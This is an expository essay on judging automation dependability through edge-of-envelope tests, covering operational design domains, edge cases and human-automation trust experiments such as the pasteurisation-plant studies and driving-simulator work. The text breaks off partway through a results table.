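# Judging the dependability of automation by observing it in risky situations beyond its normal operating limits

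## What dependability means and where normal operation ends

Automated systems fly aircraft, regulate chemical plants, keep cars in their lanes and do office work on computers. People usually see them in ordinary conditions, where most of them do well. To find out how far they can rely on a system in unusual or dangerous conditions, people watch what it does near or past the limits its designers set. Some of these people are operators, who supervise the system in use and can take over from it. Others are evaluators, who test the system to judge it and do not depend on it for any task. An edge test is a deliberate test near or beyond the normal limits.

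Suppose a car's lane-keeping assistant has held its lane through a year of commuting, mostly on dry asphalt with clear lane markings. One evening, in heavy rain, the driver reaches a stretch where road works have removed the markings. The year of good service shows that the assistant copes with the conditions it has met, but it shows very little about how the assistant will behave on this stretch. The driver cannot tell from the record whether it will keep steering correctly, switch itself off with a warning, or follow a tar seam into the next lane.

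AAA, an American motoring organisation, measured this gap by fitting a test car with a water tank and a nozzle that sprayed the whole windshield. MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech* lists four 2020 models in the test and reports that in ideal conditions no car with automatic emergency braking hit the stopped car ahead. With the spray on, 17% of runs at 25 mph ended in a collision, according to AAA's *Rained Out*, and 33% did at 35 mph, according to MotorBiscuit. Cars with lane keeping left their lanes 69% of the time in the simulated rain (ABC News, 2021), compared with 37% in ideal conditions (MotorBiscuit). The braking result is more instructive, because the systems that failed in the spray had a perfect record without it. The rig wetted only the windshield, so the test left out the standing water and glare of a real storm.

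### Dependability and trust

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They add a second definition, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. They also ask that any dependability specification state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for a given use environment. A claim that a system is dependable is therefore incomplete unless it mentions the conditions of use. Dependability can also be expressed as the degree to which reliance on a system is justified, including when conditions are unusual or risky.

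Dependability has five attributes, which the lane-keeping assistant can illustrate. Availability is readiness for correct service, which means the assistant engages when the driver presses the button. Reliability is continuity of that service, so the assistant then holds the lane for two hours without dropping out. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, which means that if the assistant fails, it does not steer into oncoming traffic. Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system, such as a corrupted update that alters its steering limits. Maintainability means that a garage can replace the windshield and recalibrate the camera behind it. The attributes can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as one such pair. For example, an assistant that switches off in light rain is safer but available less often.

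Their account of failure also explains how a system can run for a year without failing and then fail one evening. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state somewhere in the system, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the service the user receives. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it. A camera program that confuses tar seams with lane lines has that fault even on sunny days, when nothing activates it. Their account treats robustness, which is dependability with respect to faults from outside the system, as a secondary attribute, and edge tests bear on it most directly. A system can also fail while complying with its specification, because their definition of failure includes cases where the specification described the system's function inadequately. A driving assistant that wanders off an unmarked road may have failed the driver without violating its specification.

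Trust is something else. Dependability belongs to the system, whereas trust is an attitude of the person who relies on it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and they allow that the acceptance may be implicit, unthinking or even unwilling, as when someone has no alternative. They propose a way to gauge it, too: the less provision a party makes for tolerating the other's failures, the more it trusts. A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel trusts the assistant less than one who reads messages. The dry year may well have moved the driver from the first habit to the second without changing anything in the car. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how far the system deserves it. (Psychologists also study dependability as an impression that operators form, which is a separate matter from the property itself.)

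### The operating envelope

An automated system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its makers specify that it works, or in which someone has shown that it does. The idea is the same as an aircraft's flight envelope, which is the combinations of speed, altitude and load within which pilots may fly it. Engineers draw the flight envelope as a closed curve on a chart. Below a certain speed the wings stall, and above another the airframe may flutter or break.

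For driving automation, the envelope is written down as the operational design domain, or ODD, which states the conditions in which designers intend the system to function. The definition by the engineering body SAE International, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), covers restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, along with road and traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft of a standard since issued in final form, sorts the conditions into fixed scenery, environment and moving elements. It gives sample entries, such as a restriction to light rain, meaning less than 2.5 mm an hour. Entries can depend on each other, for instance a maximum speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. Under the draft, a developer who lists a broad category includes everything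 in it, so an entry that reads only "rainfall" means the system is intended to work in downpours too.

Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, which let drivers take their eyes off the road, had an unusually plain ODD. California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted it only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Outside those conditions the driver could not engage the system, according to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan*. The lane-keeping car's wet evening would have been outside this domain because of both the weather and the time of day. Mercedes left the system out of its refreshed S-Class, and Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, attributes the decision to cost and to the limited benefit for customers of a system that worked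 only in narrow conditions.

A written boundary is only a specified limit. It can differ from the demonstrated limit, the furthest point at which someone has shown that the system works, and from the physical limit, where the system breaks down. For example, a maker might specify lane keeping for rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, testers might have watched it work at 6 mm, and the camera might lose the road at 15 mm. Limits in that order leave a safety margin. Airliner certification requires such margins. Test pilots dive a new type past its maximum operating speed to a higher demonstrated speed, and the structure must carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Nothing guarantees the same order elsewhere. Where a maker cannot demonstrate safety throughout the defined conditions, the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* recommends restricting the conditions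 further, which amounts to moving the specified limit back inside the demonstrated one.

A wing that carries two and a half times the aircraft's weight will also carry twice the weight, so a test at the limit is good evidence for much of the range within it. Such a test gives no similar assurance for learned software. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, describes a system trained on dry roads and wet roads that then meets a damp one (Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, 2026). The system may arbitrarily treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet, so it can fail in the middle of its written envelope, between two conditions it was trained on.

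### Edge cases, corner cases and rare cases

Engineers call situations like these "edge cases", but they do not agree on what the term means. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reserve it for a rare situation that needs specific design attention and has not received it. They define a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions, though the combination may be rare. If the system handles the combination without special work, it is only a corner case, however rare it is. It becomes an edge case if it is infrequent and also produces some new effect in the system's behaviour.

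BSI's *Edge case* (2022) instead defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value of one parameter, and a corner case as a combination of several such values. Industry uses the terms even more loosely. Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* (2025) describes a flatbed truck carrying a car that faces backwards. The camera system of a following car misidentifies the carried car as an oncoming vehicle, and a Porsche engineer calls this "a classic corner case". By Koopman's criterion it is an edge case, because it is rare and triggers a fault.

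Under the BSI definition, an evaluator can list the edge cases from weather tables and traffic statistics before anyone has built the car, whereas under Koopman's the list depends on the car. Light haze that no human driver would remark on counts if it blinds the perception software. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman (2018) describes edge cases as "the stuff you didn't think of", and a case stops being one once engineers have thought of it and dealt with it.

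In his 2026 essay, Koopman goes further and counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the street. He adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle means by definition that it met an edge case. This makes the term much less useful, because calling something an edge case then doesn't explain the mistake or help predict the next one. An intermediate definition works better for testing: an edge case is a rare or extreme situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers provided for. This definition depends on the particular system, and an evaluator can apply it before a crash.

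### Agents without a written envelope

All this assumes that designers specified the conditions a system should handle, which is often untrue of AI agents. An agent in the current sense is a language model with access to tools. At each step it either replies in text or calls a tool, such as a command line or another program, and the tool's output feeds into the next step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed set of tasks and only the tools they need, from general-purpose ones such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. A domain-specific agent that rebooks airline passengers could have something close to an ODD, with a list of permitted transactions and a refund limit.

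Nobody has written the equivalent for a general-purpose agent, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a complete one. The user sets the goal after the developer has released the system, and the environment is whatever is on the user's machine. Many of the conditions that matter also have no unit of measurement. Rain can be measured in millimetres per hour, but there is no scale for how misleading an email thread is or how ambiguous an instruction is. A usage policy lists forbidden uses but doesn't state the conditions in which the agent works.

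Before agents were common, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that the lack of a defined operational envelope had made it intractable to evaluate the risk and safety of general-purpose models, because they had too many possible applications and therefore too many possible risks. She proposed choosing an application domain, writing an ODD for the model in that domain, and assessing hazards against it. "Intractable" seems right for judging whether such a model is dependable in general, but it is too strong for narrower questions. An evaluator can show that an agent deletes the wrong files in a particular set-up without defining an envelope.

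Later proposals fill the gap in different ways. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) suggests setting an agent's boundary around the tasks it consistently performs well. This boundary is demonstrated rather than specified, so it gives users no promise to hold the developer to. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) would define the domain by legitimacy as well as feasibility, since a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. The addition suits software agents particularly well. An agent that opens the payroll database without authority is past its limit, even if the task is well within its abilities.

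### Three purposes of an edge test

Evaluators test at and beyond the limits of normal operation for different reasons, and a test that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another. When the aim is to find faults, the harshest situations are the most useful, and even a single failure is valuable because engineers can trace its cause and repair it. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommend doing this with fault injection, the deliberate introduction of a failure such as a lost sensor signal, as a more efficient way to test edge cases.

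To locate the limit, the evaluator raises the rainfall in steps, holds everything else constant, and notes where the car begins to wander. This works only if there is a quantity to increase, which is another thing general-purpose agents tend to lack. The evaluator also wants to know what happens beyond the limit, so ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the correct response may be to refuse to engage.

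Supporting a judgement of dependability is the hardest of the three, because the judgement has to cover situations that nobody tested. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar distinction between fault removal, which reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain, how often they will appear and with what consequences. A forecast needs the operational profile, meaning the frequencies with which different situations occur in real use, and a set of situations chosen for their difficulty does not preserve those frequencies. A run without failures is also weaker evidence than it may seem, partly for statistical reasons. Testers also face the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an observed output is correct. The specification usually settles this inside the envelope but may give no answer beyond it. AAA's 69% is a sound reason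 to distrust lane keeping when water is streaming down the windshield, but it is not the share of rainy journeys on which these cars leave their lanes. To estimate that share, an evaluator would have to know how often, how hard and on what roads it rains.

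## How operators infer dependability from what they see a machine do

The operator of a machine usually has much less to go on than an evaluator, who can collect figures to work out a failure rate. The operator has watched the machine for some weeks, has seen it work well and perhaps go wrong once or twice, and has to decide how far to rely on it. One widely cited account of how people make this judgement comes from research on couples.

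### Predictability, dependability and faith

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust in a partner into three components, which they expected to develop over the relationship. Predictability concerns acts, as when a man whose wife has come home by seven every evening for a year expects her by seven tonight. Dependability concerns dispositions. At some point he stops keeping track of the evenings and concludes that she is someone who keeps her word. Faith concerns things the past is a poor guide to, such as how she would treat him if he became seriously ill. Dependability here means one partner's impression of the other, which may be mistaken.

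Risk becomes relevant when people move from judging a partner's acts to judging the partner's dispositions. The questionnaire *Trust Scale* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) describes dependability as the qualities of a partner that "warrant confidence in the face of risk and potential hurt". Five of its 17 statements measure dependability. In one, respondents rate how certain they are that their partner would not cheat, even with an opportunity and no chance of getting caught. Another is about letting the partner do things that other people would find too threatening. The predictability statements are mostly about whether the partner behaves consistently from day to day.

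Good behaviour in easy circumstances does not reveal a disposition, because it has too many possible explanations. Someone who collects a friend from the station on a free evening may be devoted or may just have nothing better to do. If she leaves an important meeting to do it, we can rule out the second explanation, because someone who cared little would have stayed. Trust also requires that the person trusting could lose something. A friend who could just as easily have taken a taxi was not really depending on her. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, includes this exposure in its definition of trust as an attitude towards an agent, either a person or a machine, in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

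The 1985 study is weak support for the later research that relies on it. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* (2025), Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" by today's standards, meaning it had too few participants to give reliable results. He says readers should treat its results as preliminary, but he still defends the theory and the questionnaire. Others have since tested both on larger samples. In *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, Campbell and Camanto (2025) report that the three components appear in the answers of a large sample, although the best set of questionnaire statements differs slightly from the original.

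The evidence gave less support to the idea that trust grows as partners come through risky situations together. Campbell and Camanto compared 387 people in relationships of less than six months with 460 in relationships of more than five years. Average trust was about equally high in both groups, if anything slightly higher in the new relationships. The lack of growth is more striking because couples who lose trust in each other tend to separate, which should have raised the average among the long-standing ones. However, the study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how trust changed within any one couple. A high score after three months may also have a very different basis from the same score after ten years, and Campbell and Camanto do not conclude that experience is irrelevant.

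In a later two-year study of couples, Rempel and a student found that people's interpretations of a conflict explained changes in trust better than the events themselves. It mattered whether people attributed their partner's bad behaviour to bad motives. Similarly, an operator who sees a pump overshoot its target can blame a worn valve, which can be replaced, or conclude that the controller is badly designed. Only the second explanation gives him a reason to expect trouble elsewhere.

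### Muir's extension to machines

Bonnie Muir, a researcher in human factors, applied the model to machines in papers of 1987 and 1994. She combined it with the work of the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had described trust as a set of expectations. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reproduces the resulting grid. (This is Jieun Lee, whose thesis is separate from the 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See.)

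Barber distinguished three kinds of expectation, all of which a patient holds before an operation. She expects the natural and moral order to persist, so that wounds will heal as they always have. She expects the surgeon to be technically competent. She also expects him to meet his fiduciary responsibility, which means putting her interests before his own where his duty requires it. Muir made these expectations the rows of her grid and used predictability, dependability and faith as the columns. In the row for competence, a person expects first that the machine will behave predictably, then that it has a dependable nature, and finally that it will remain dependable. In the row for responsibility, the person expects first consistently responsible behaviour, then a responsible nature, and finally that this nature will last.

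Lee defines Muir's three terms as they apply to a machine. Predictability is the perceived consistency of its actions in a given situation. Dependability is the extent to which operators can rely on the capability of the whole machine, rather than particular components. Faith is the expectation that it will perform in future situations for which its past behaviour provides no evidence. Muir also adopted the order of development from the 1985 paper, predicting that an operator's trust in an unfamiliar machine would rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

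These definitions do not require the operator to have seen the machine in danger. The claim that operators can judge a machine dependable only after watching it under risk or outside its normal range is an inference from Rempel's account of couples, although Muir could easily be read as making it. The inference is plausible, but the analogy is loose. A situation that requires sacrifice tests a partner's motives because it gives an uncaring person a reason to behave badly. A pump has no motives, so a demanding situation can test only its capacity, by requiring something that a weak pump cannot deliver.

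Muir's successors also had difficulty with the odd phrase "faith in motives". According to Lee, John Lee and Neville Moray replaced the three components in 1992 with performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). The change matters for how operators infer dependability because they can learn about process and purpose from a manual or an engineer. Someone who knows that a lane-keeping assistant relies on painted lines can doubt that it will cope on an unmarked road before seeing it on one.

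### Why one success under strain can outweigh many routine ones

Simple arithmetic shows why a demanding situation helps an operator judge a machine, without relying on the psychology of couples. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine is either good or poor and the operator cannot tell which by looking at it. In routine work, the good machine succeeds 99.9% of the time and the poor one 99%. At the edge of the operating envelope, those rates fall to 90% and 30%.

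By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that the machine is good by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observation if the machine is good, divided by its probability if the machine is poor. A success at the edge has a ratio of 0.90/0.30, or 3. If the operator began with even odds, he should now think it three to one that he has the good machine, a probability of 75%. A routine success has a ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and barely moves the odds. The number *n* of routine successes that equals one success at the edge satisfies

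(0.999/0.99)^*n* = 3, so *n* = ln 3 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 121.

| Situation | Good machine succeeds | Poor machine succeeds | A success multiplies the odds on "good" by | A failure divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.9% | 99% | 1.009 | 10 |
| Edge | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The last column shows that a failure in routine work is stronger evidence that the machine is poor than a failure at the edge. Even a good machine fails one edge trial in ten, so the operator can partly excuse a failure there, whereas a routine failure is ten times as likely with the poor machine as with the good one. But routine failures are rare. The poor machine fails only once in a hundred tasks on average, and it has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred without a failure, compared with 90% for the good machine. An operator who has seen no failures in a month could therefore easily have either machine.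 Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and an operator who has seen only routine work has little evidence for making fine distinctions.

The table also suggests why trust should fall faster than it grows. Rempel explains this in couples by noting that people who trust highly already expect nearly perfect behaviour, so a bad deed can lower their opinion much more than a good one can raise it. The arithmetic gives a similar result without appealing to feelings. When success is nearly certain with either machine, it provides almost no information, and one routine failure cancels about 254 routine successes.

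These results depend on several assumptions. The first is that the operator knows the success rates, but operators almost never do, and the figure of 121 is very sensitive to those rates. If the poor machine succeeded 80% of the time at the edge, one edge success would provide only as much evidence as about 13 routine ones. If the two machines were equally good in routine work, no number of routine successes would distinguish them. AAA's cars with automatic braking were close to this case, since all of them stopped in time until AAA turned on the water. Failure at the edge also does not help the operator tell the machines apart when the situation is so severe that neither has any real chance of succeeding.

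The example also assumes that the trials are independent, so that each outcome provides fresh evidence. But 121 dry commutes along the same road are more like one trial repeated 121 times, and they provide less evidence than 121 independent trials would. The same applies at the edge of the car's operating limits. A car that has crossed an unmarked stretch in the rain once will probably do so again an hour later, so the second crossing should not triple the odds again. The example further assumes that a machine that does better at the edge also does better in routine work, which need not be true. Finally, it assumes that the operator can recognise when the machine is at the edge, but a passenger may not notice that the car has just coped with something very difficult.

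### The simulated pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports the best-known experiments on how operators judge a machine. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated how much they trusted its automation. Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation, describes how it works. Raw milk runs into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve that sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C leaves as finished product, hotter milk has burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator sets the heating by hand but can either run the pump manually or leave it to an automatic controller. The goal is to pasteurise as much milk as possible.

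The experimenters introduced faults in the pump's behavior and in its display. In Lee's version, a constant fault made the pump run 10% faster than the operator had requested, and a variable fault made its rate vary randomly around the requested rate. The display was either accurate or had its own constant or variable fault. Combining three pump states with three display states gave nine plants, and each participant ran all nine.

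Muir and Moray's participants were graduate students. Those in the first experiment had experience of process control or thermodynamics, and those in the second were engineers. The original group must have been small, because Lee describes a later group of twelve as larger. After each session, participants answered questions about the machine's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust. Muir and Moray then examined which of the first three best predicted overall trust at successive points as the operators gained experience.

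The researchers had expected predictability to matter first and faith last, but they found the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. A newcomer has no record of the machine's behavior, so his trust must come from something else, perhaps its reputation or his general opinion of machines. Holmes reached a similar view of couples after the 1985 paper. Campbell and Camanto recount that he described early trust as naive hope, which only later rests on evidence about the partner. They looked for this change by checking whether faith contributed more to overall trust in new relationships than in old ones, but the differences were too small to matter.

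The experiments also showed that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the performance of the plant as a whole. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, these were errors that did not become failures, because the finished milk was as good as before. Whether the operators' reaction is rational depends on what the fault implies about other conditions. A pump that runs a steady 10% fast does no harm if the operator sets a lower flow rate to compensate. But if the offset suggests that nobody calibrated the controller, the operator has good reason to wonder how it will behave at untried flow rates. Small faults like this are among the few clues that routine work gives operators about how automation will behave in difficult conditions.

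Operators who had lost confidence in one function of a component also trusted its other functions less, but their trust in an independent component of the same plant, and in other systems, did not change. This seems a sensible way to generalise. Two functions of one pump share hardware and a designer, so a defect in one makes a defect in the other more likely. It would work poorly in a plant where separate components ran on the same faulty software.

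Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. An operator with high trust is therefore likely to miss the rare events that ought to lower it. An operator with low trust takes over by hand and no longer sees what the automation would have done. In both cases, the operator is less likely to see evidence that would correct the first impression. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

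### The replications

Lee repeated the experiment in Study I of the thesis with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Three of them let the vat run out of its permitted range and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, which outlines the plan for this replication, shows that the researchers expected faith to come first, as it had in 1996. Instead, rated dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points that Lee examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the test session without faults. On its own, it accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in trust, compared with 42% to 83% for predictability and 26% to 69% for faith.

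Study III used twelve engineering students, six of them women, to match the original participants more closely. Ten completed it without a crash. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at the start and at most later points, although faith was the best predictor among participants who felt they understood how all the parts of the plant worked. Lee also found dependability to be the best predictor in an experiment with drivers of a simulated car. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports two more experiments with the rebuilt plant, one of them with engineering students. In both, dependability was the best predictor at first, with predictability and faith following later.

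These results contradict both the order that Muir predicted and the order that she and Moray found. However, they are not fully independent of each other, because all the pasteurisation replications used the same simulator, Lee co-wrote the article by Long and colleagues, and the thesis takes some of the statistics in Study III from that article's manuscript. The thesis and the article may well share some of their data.

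Nine participants are also very few for ranking three predictors. If predictability accounts for 42% of the variation in trust, its correlation with trust is about 0.65. With nine people, the true correlation could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.92, by the usual approximation. For dependability, with a correlation of about 0.95, the range is roughly 0.77 to 0.99. Because the ranges overlap, dependability could have ranked first in one small group partly by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, since dependability ranked first repeatedly, but the size of its lead remains uncertain. Participants in Study I needed almost ten training sessions on average before the test sessions began, which partly explains why researchers recruit so few.

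The three ratings also overlapped heavily. People who called the pump predictable tended to call it dependable, and at two of the four points the overlap was so strong that Lee could not reliably separate their effects on trust. When Lee analysed them separately for the first training session, predictability and faith together explained trust about as well as dependability did alone. Muir and Moray had reported the same kind of overlap in their data.

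The wording of the questions is a more basic problem. Participants in Lee's study rated dependability by answering "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and overall trust by answering "To what extent do you trust the pump?" These must sound like nearly the same question to most people, so it would be surprising if the answers did not agree. Dependability may therefore have predicted trust more because of what the English and Japanese words for trust mean than because of how people reason from what they have seen. The question on faith comes closest to what an edge test investigates, since it concerns whether the pump will cope with other system states in the future. Faith was the weakest predictor at three of the four points in Study I. If the finding is sound, the operators' trust had rather little to do with how they thought the pump would handle unfamiliar conditions.

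Trust ratings are also only loosely related to what people do. Lee and See insist on distinguishing trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. In Study I, the correlation between trust in the pump and time spent in automatic mode was only 0.31. Lee calculated it over 324 runs, but these came from nine people, three of whom always used the automatic pump and three of whom never did. The group used automatic mode about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the 1996 study. To explain the difference, Lee suggests that people are now more familiar with automation, and that the difficulty of the manual task may have reduced participants' confidence in themselves. If the second explanation is right, much of the reliance had nothing to do with how good the pump was.

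Study I only partly reproduced the sensitivity to harmless faults. Mean trust fell from 83 out of 100 with an accurate display to 75 with one that varied at random, but faults in the pump's actual behaviour had no reliable effect, perhaps partly because participants did not notice them. The pump's random scatter had a standard deviation of just 2% of the requested flow, and scores were as good on plants with this fault and an accurate display as on plants with no faults. Nine of the twelve participants said afterwards that they had been aware of errors, but they could not tell how the errors in the display differed from those in the pump, whereas the 1996 participants apparently could. Operators cannot infer anything from a fault they do not notice, which is one reason for evaluators to record what a machine does instead of relying on the impressions of the people who work with it.

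Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The worst possible outcome was a simulated shutdown, and Lee notes that they knew they were safe and would receive neither a penalty nor a bonus for their performance. This may be why predictability contributed so little to trust. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied trust in automation in use on the railways, and Lee cites it as finding that predictability was among the important factors for professional operators, who cannot risk overlooking minor errors. Lee suggests that the leading component of trust may depend on how much risk people perceive. If so, the milk plant was poorly suited to testing the link between dependability and risk that Rempel and his colleagues had proposed. To test it, researchers would have to vary what operators see, comparing those who have watched the machine in serious difficulty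 with those who have seen it only in normal operation.

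## What happens when operators are shown the limits

Routine work teaches operators little about how a machine behaves in difficulty, so an obvious remedy is to show them its limits on purpose. Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Underbrink argued for this in 2013 because past experience with a machine may not justify predictions about novel situations. A year of commuting in dry weather, for example, may not show a driver how the car will behave in rain. Hoffman and his colleagues proposed active exploration, in which workers try the machine on tasks of their own choosing, including some it may fail, to find out what it can and cannot do.

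Few drivers could safely explore a car this way on a public road. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, therefore proposes using a driving simulator, much as airlines train pilots for emergencies. He cites research on antilock brakes, which startled some drivers so much that they defeated the system and crashed. One group of drivers would train with an unfamiliar assistance system in routine situations only. The other would also face extreme situations, with fog, snow or ice and with animals or debris in the road. The training would include hazards that the system misses, false alarms, and hazards it handles faster than a person could.

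About a month later, both groups would drive again, partly in situations they had met in training and partly in similar but new ones. Miller expects the drivers with extreme training to judge more accurately how far to trust the system and to drive better, even in routine traffic. The paper proposes the study but reports no results. The design is good because it would test whether the lesson lasts and whether drivers learned anything beyond the particular hazards in the training.

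### Better calibration or just less trust

A driver who has watched a car fail in the simulator may trust it less in every situation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which studies what happens when lay users learn an AI model's limitations, distinguishes calibration from a merely high or low level of trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test calibration by varying how trustworthy the system is and measuring how much people rely on it.

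One simple measure compares two probabilities:

*D* = P(driver relies on the system, if it would cope) − P(driver relies on it, if it would fail).

A driver who relies on the system in exactly the right situations has a *D* of 1, and one who pays no attention to the situation has a *D* of 0. The figures below are invented.

| Driver | Relies when the system would cope | Relies when it would fail | *D* |
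|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| After training that only frightened him | 45% | 40% | 0.05 |
| After training that taught him the limits | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |

The frightened driver is no better than before at telling the two kinds of situation apart, but he is less exposed to the system's failures because he now relies on it in 40% of the situations where it would fail instead of 90%. A drop in trust alone can therefore prevent accidents, but the driver also gives up more than half of the help the system could have given him. To tell the second row from the third, an experimenter needs some situations that the system can handle and some that it cannot. Most experiments on this subject lack one or the other, or measure only how people feel about the system.

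### The trust fall

Miller had earlier helped run an experiment at Stanford University, published in 2016 and named after the trust fall, a team-building exercise in which someone falls backwards and relies on colleagues to catch them. The experiment put 42 people, aged 18 to 74, in a full-vehicle simulator. They first learned what an automated car could do, then faced a sudden hazard and could either let the car act or take over.

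Half of the participants had a more capable car than the others. On a stretch without lane markings, for example, the more capable car kept driving, weaving slightly within its lane, while the other shut down and left the steering to the driver. After five such events, another car cut in sharply. Both versions would have avoided it, and the experimenters had made a collision impossible whatever the driver did.

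Thirty of the 42 drivers took evasive action: 17 of the 21 with the weaker car and 13 of the 21 with the better one. This difference is in the expected direction but would arise by chance about one time in six. The experiment also cannot show which group was better calibrated, because both cars would have coped and so it measured only the first of the two probabilities in *D*. The earlier events gave drivers little basis for a prediction anyway, because a car that cannot handle an unmarked road may still be excellent at emergency avoidance.

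Many drivers intervened in the earlier events even when the automation would have handled them perfectly, so they never saw what it could do. In a simulator, a trainer could avoid this by asking drivers to keep their hands off the wheel during some demonstrations. Doing this on a road would be reckless.

The drivers' stated expectations also matched poorly with their actions. Of the 17 who said afterwards that they had expected the computer to deal with the car cutting in, 15 had taken over anyway. Of the 25 who said they had not expected it to, 10 had left it to the computer. The experimenters asked only after the event, so hindsight may have affected the drivers' answers, but a questionnaire alone would clearly have given a poor picture of their reliance on the computer.

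### Warnings, malfunctions and recovery

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany, published in 2019, measured how people's trust in an automated car changed during a single drive. They distinguished take-over requests, in which the car reaches a design limit and hands back control with a warning, from malfunctions, which are sudden errors in conditions the car should handle. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove along a motorway, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. About halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them. It gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

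Average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after the malfunction. It recovered to 5.74 one manoeuvre later and reached 5.99 by the last, compared with 5.72 among people who had seen no malfunction on the drive. That final gap may well be chance, but anyone who simply counted failures should still have trusted the car less at the end than before the malfunction. Perhaps these people gave the car credit for stopping safely, which is good evidence of what it does when it can no longer drive. They may equally have forgotten the malfunction too soon. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a rating of 5.99 does not correspond to any particular failure rate. A first take-over request also reduced trust only briefly, but a second one, near the end, began a decline that had not reversed when the session finished.

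The second experiment, with 47 people, tested a remedy. The researchers told half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction during practice. When the malfunction occurred in the main drive, trust fell by 0.08 points among participants who had this preparation and by 0.47 among those who did not. These two groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested each group's drop separately, not whether the two drops differed.

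The second experiment cannot separate the effects of the explanation and the experience because the preparation combined them. In the first experiment, everyone had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but without any explanation, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when it happened again. If the two experiments are comparable, the explanation seems to have had more effect than the experience. This would be evidence against the idea that people only need to watch a machine fail.

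Lee ran a similar experiment in Study II of the thesis that also contains the pasteurisation replications. Fifty-six drivers, half of them women, took four drives in a simulated car that steered, kept its distance and changed lanes by itself. Everyone learned beforehand that the automation would sometimes stop and leave the driving to them. Half also learned why, with heavy fog and broken sensors as examples, and saw what the warning would look like. On the third drive, the automation gave five seconds' notice on a curve and then disengaged. The reason was sudden fog, which counts as a design limit, for half of the drivers and a malfunction with no visible cause for the rest. The fourth drive had no errors.

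The table gives the average changes in trust on a scale from 0 to 100, with 14 drivers in each group.

| Instructions | Reason for disengaging | Fall after the third drive | Rise after the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Fog | 1.2 | 2.5 |
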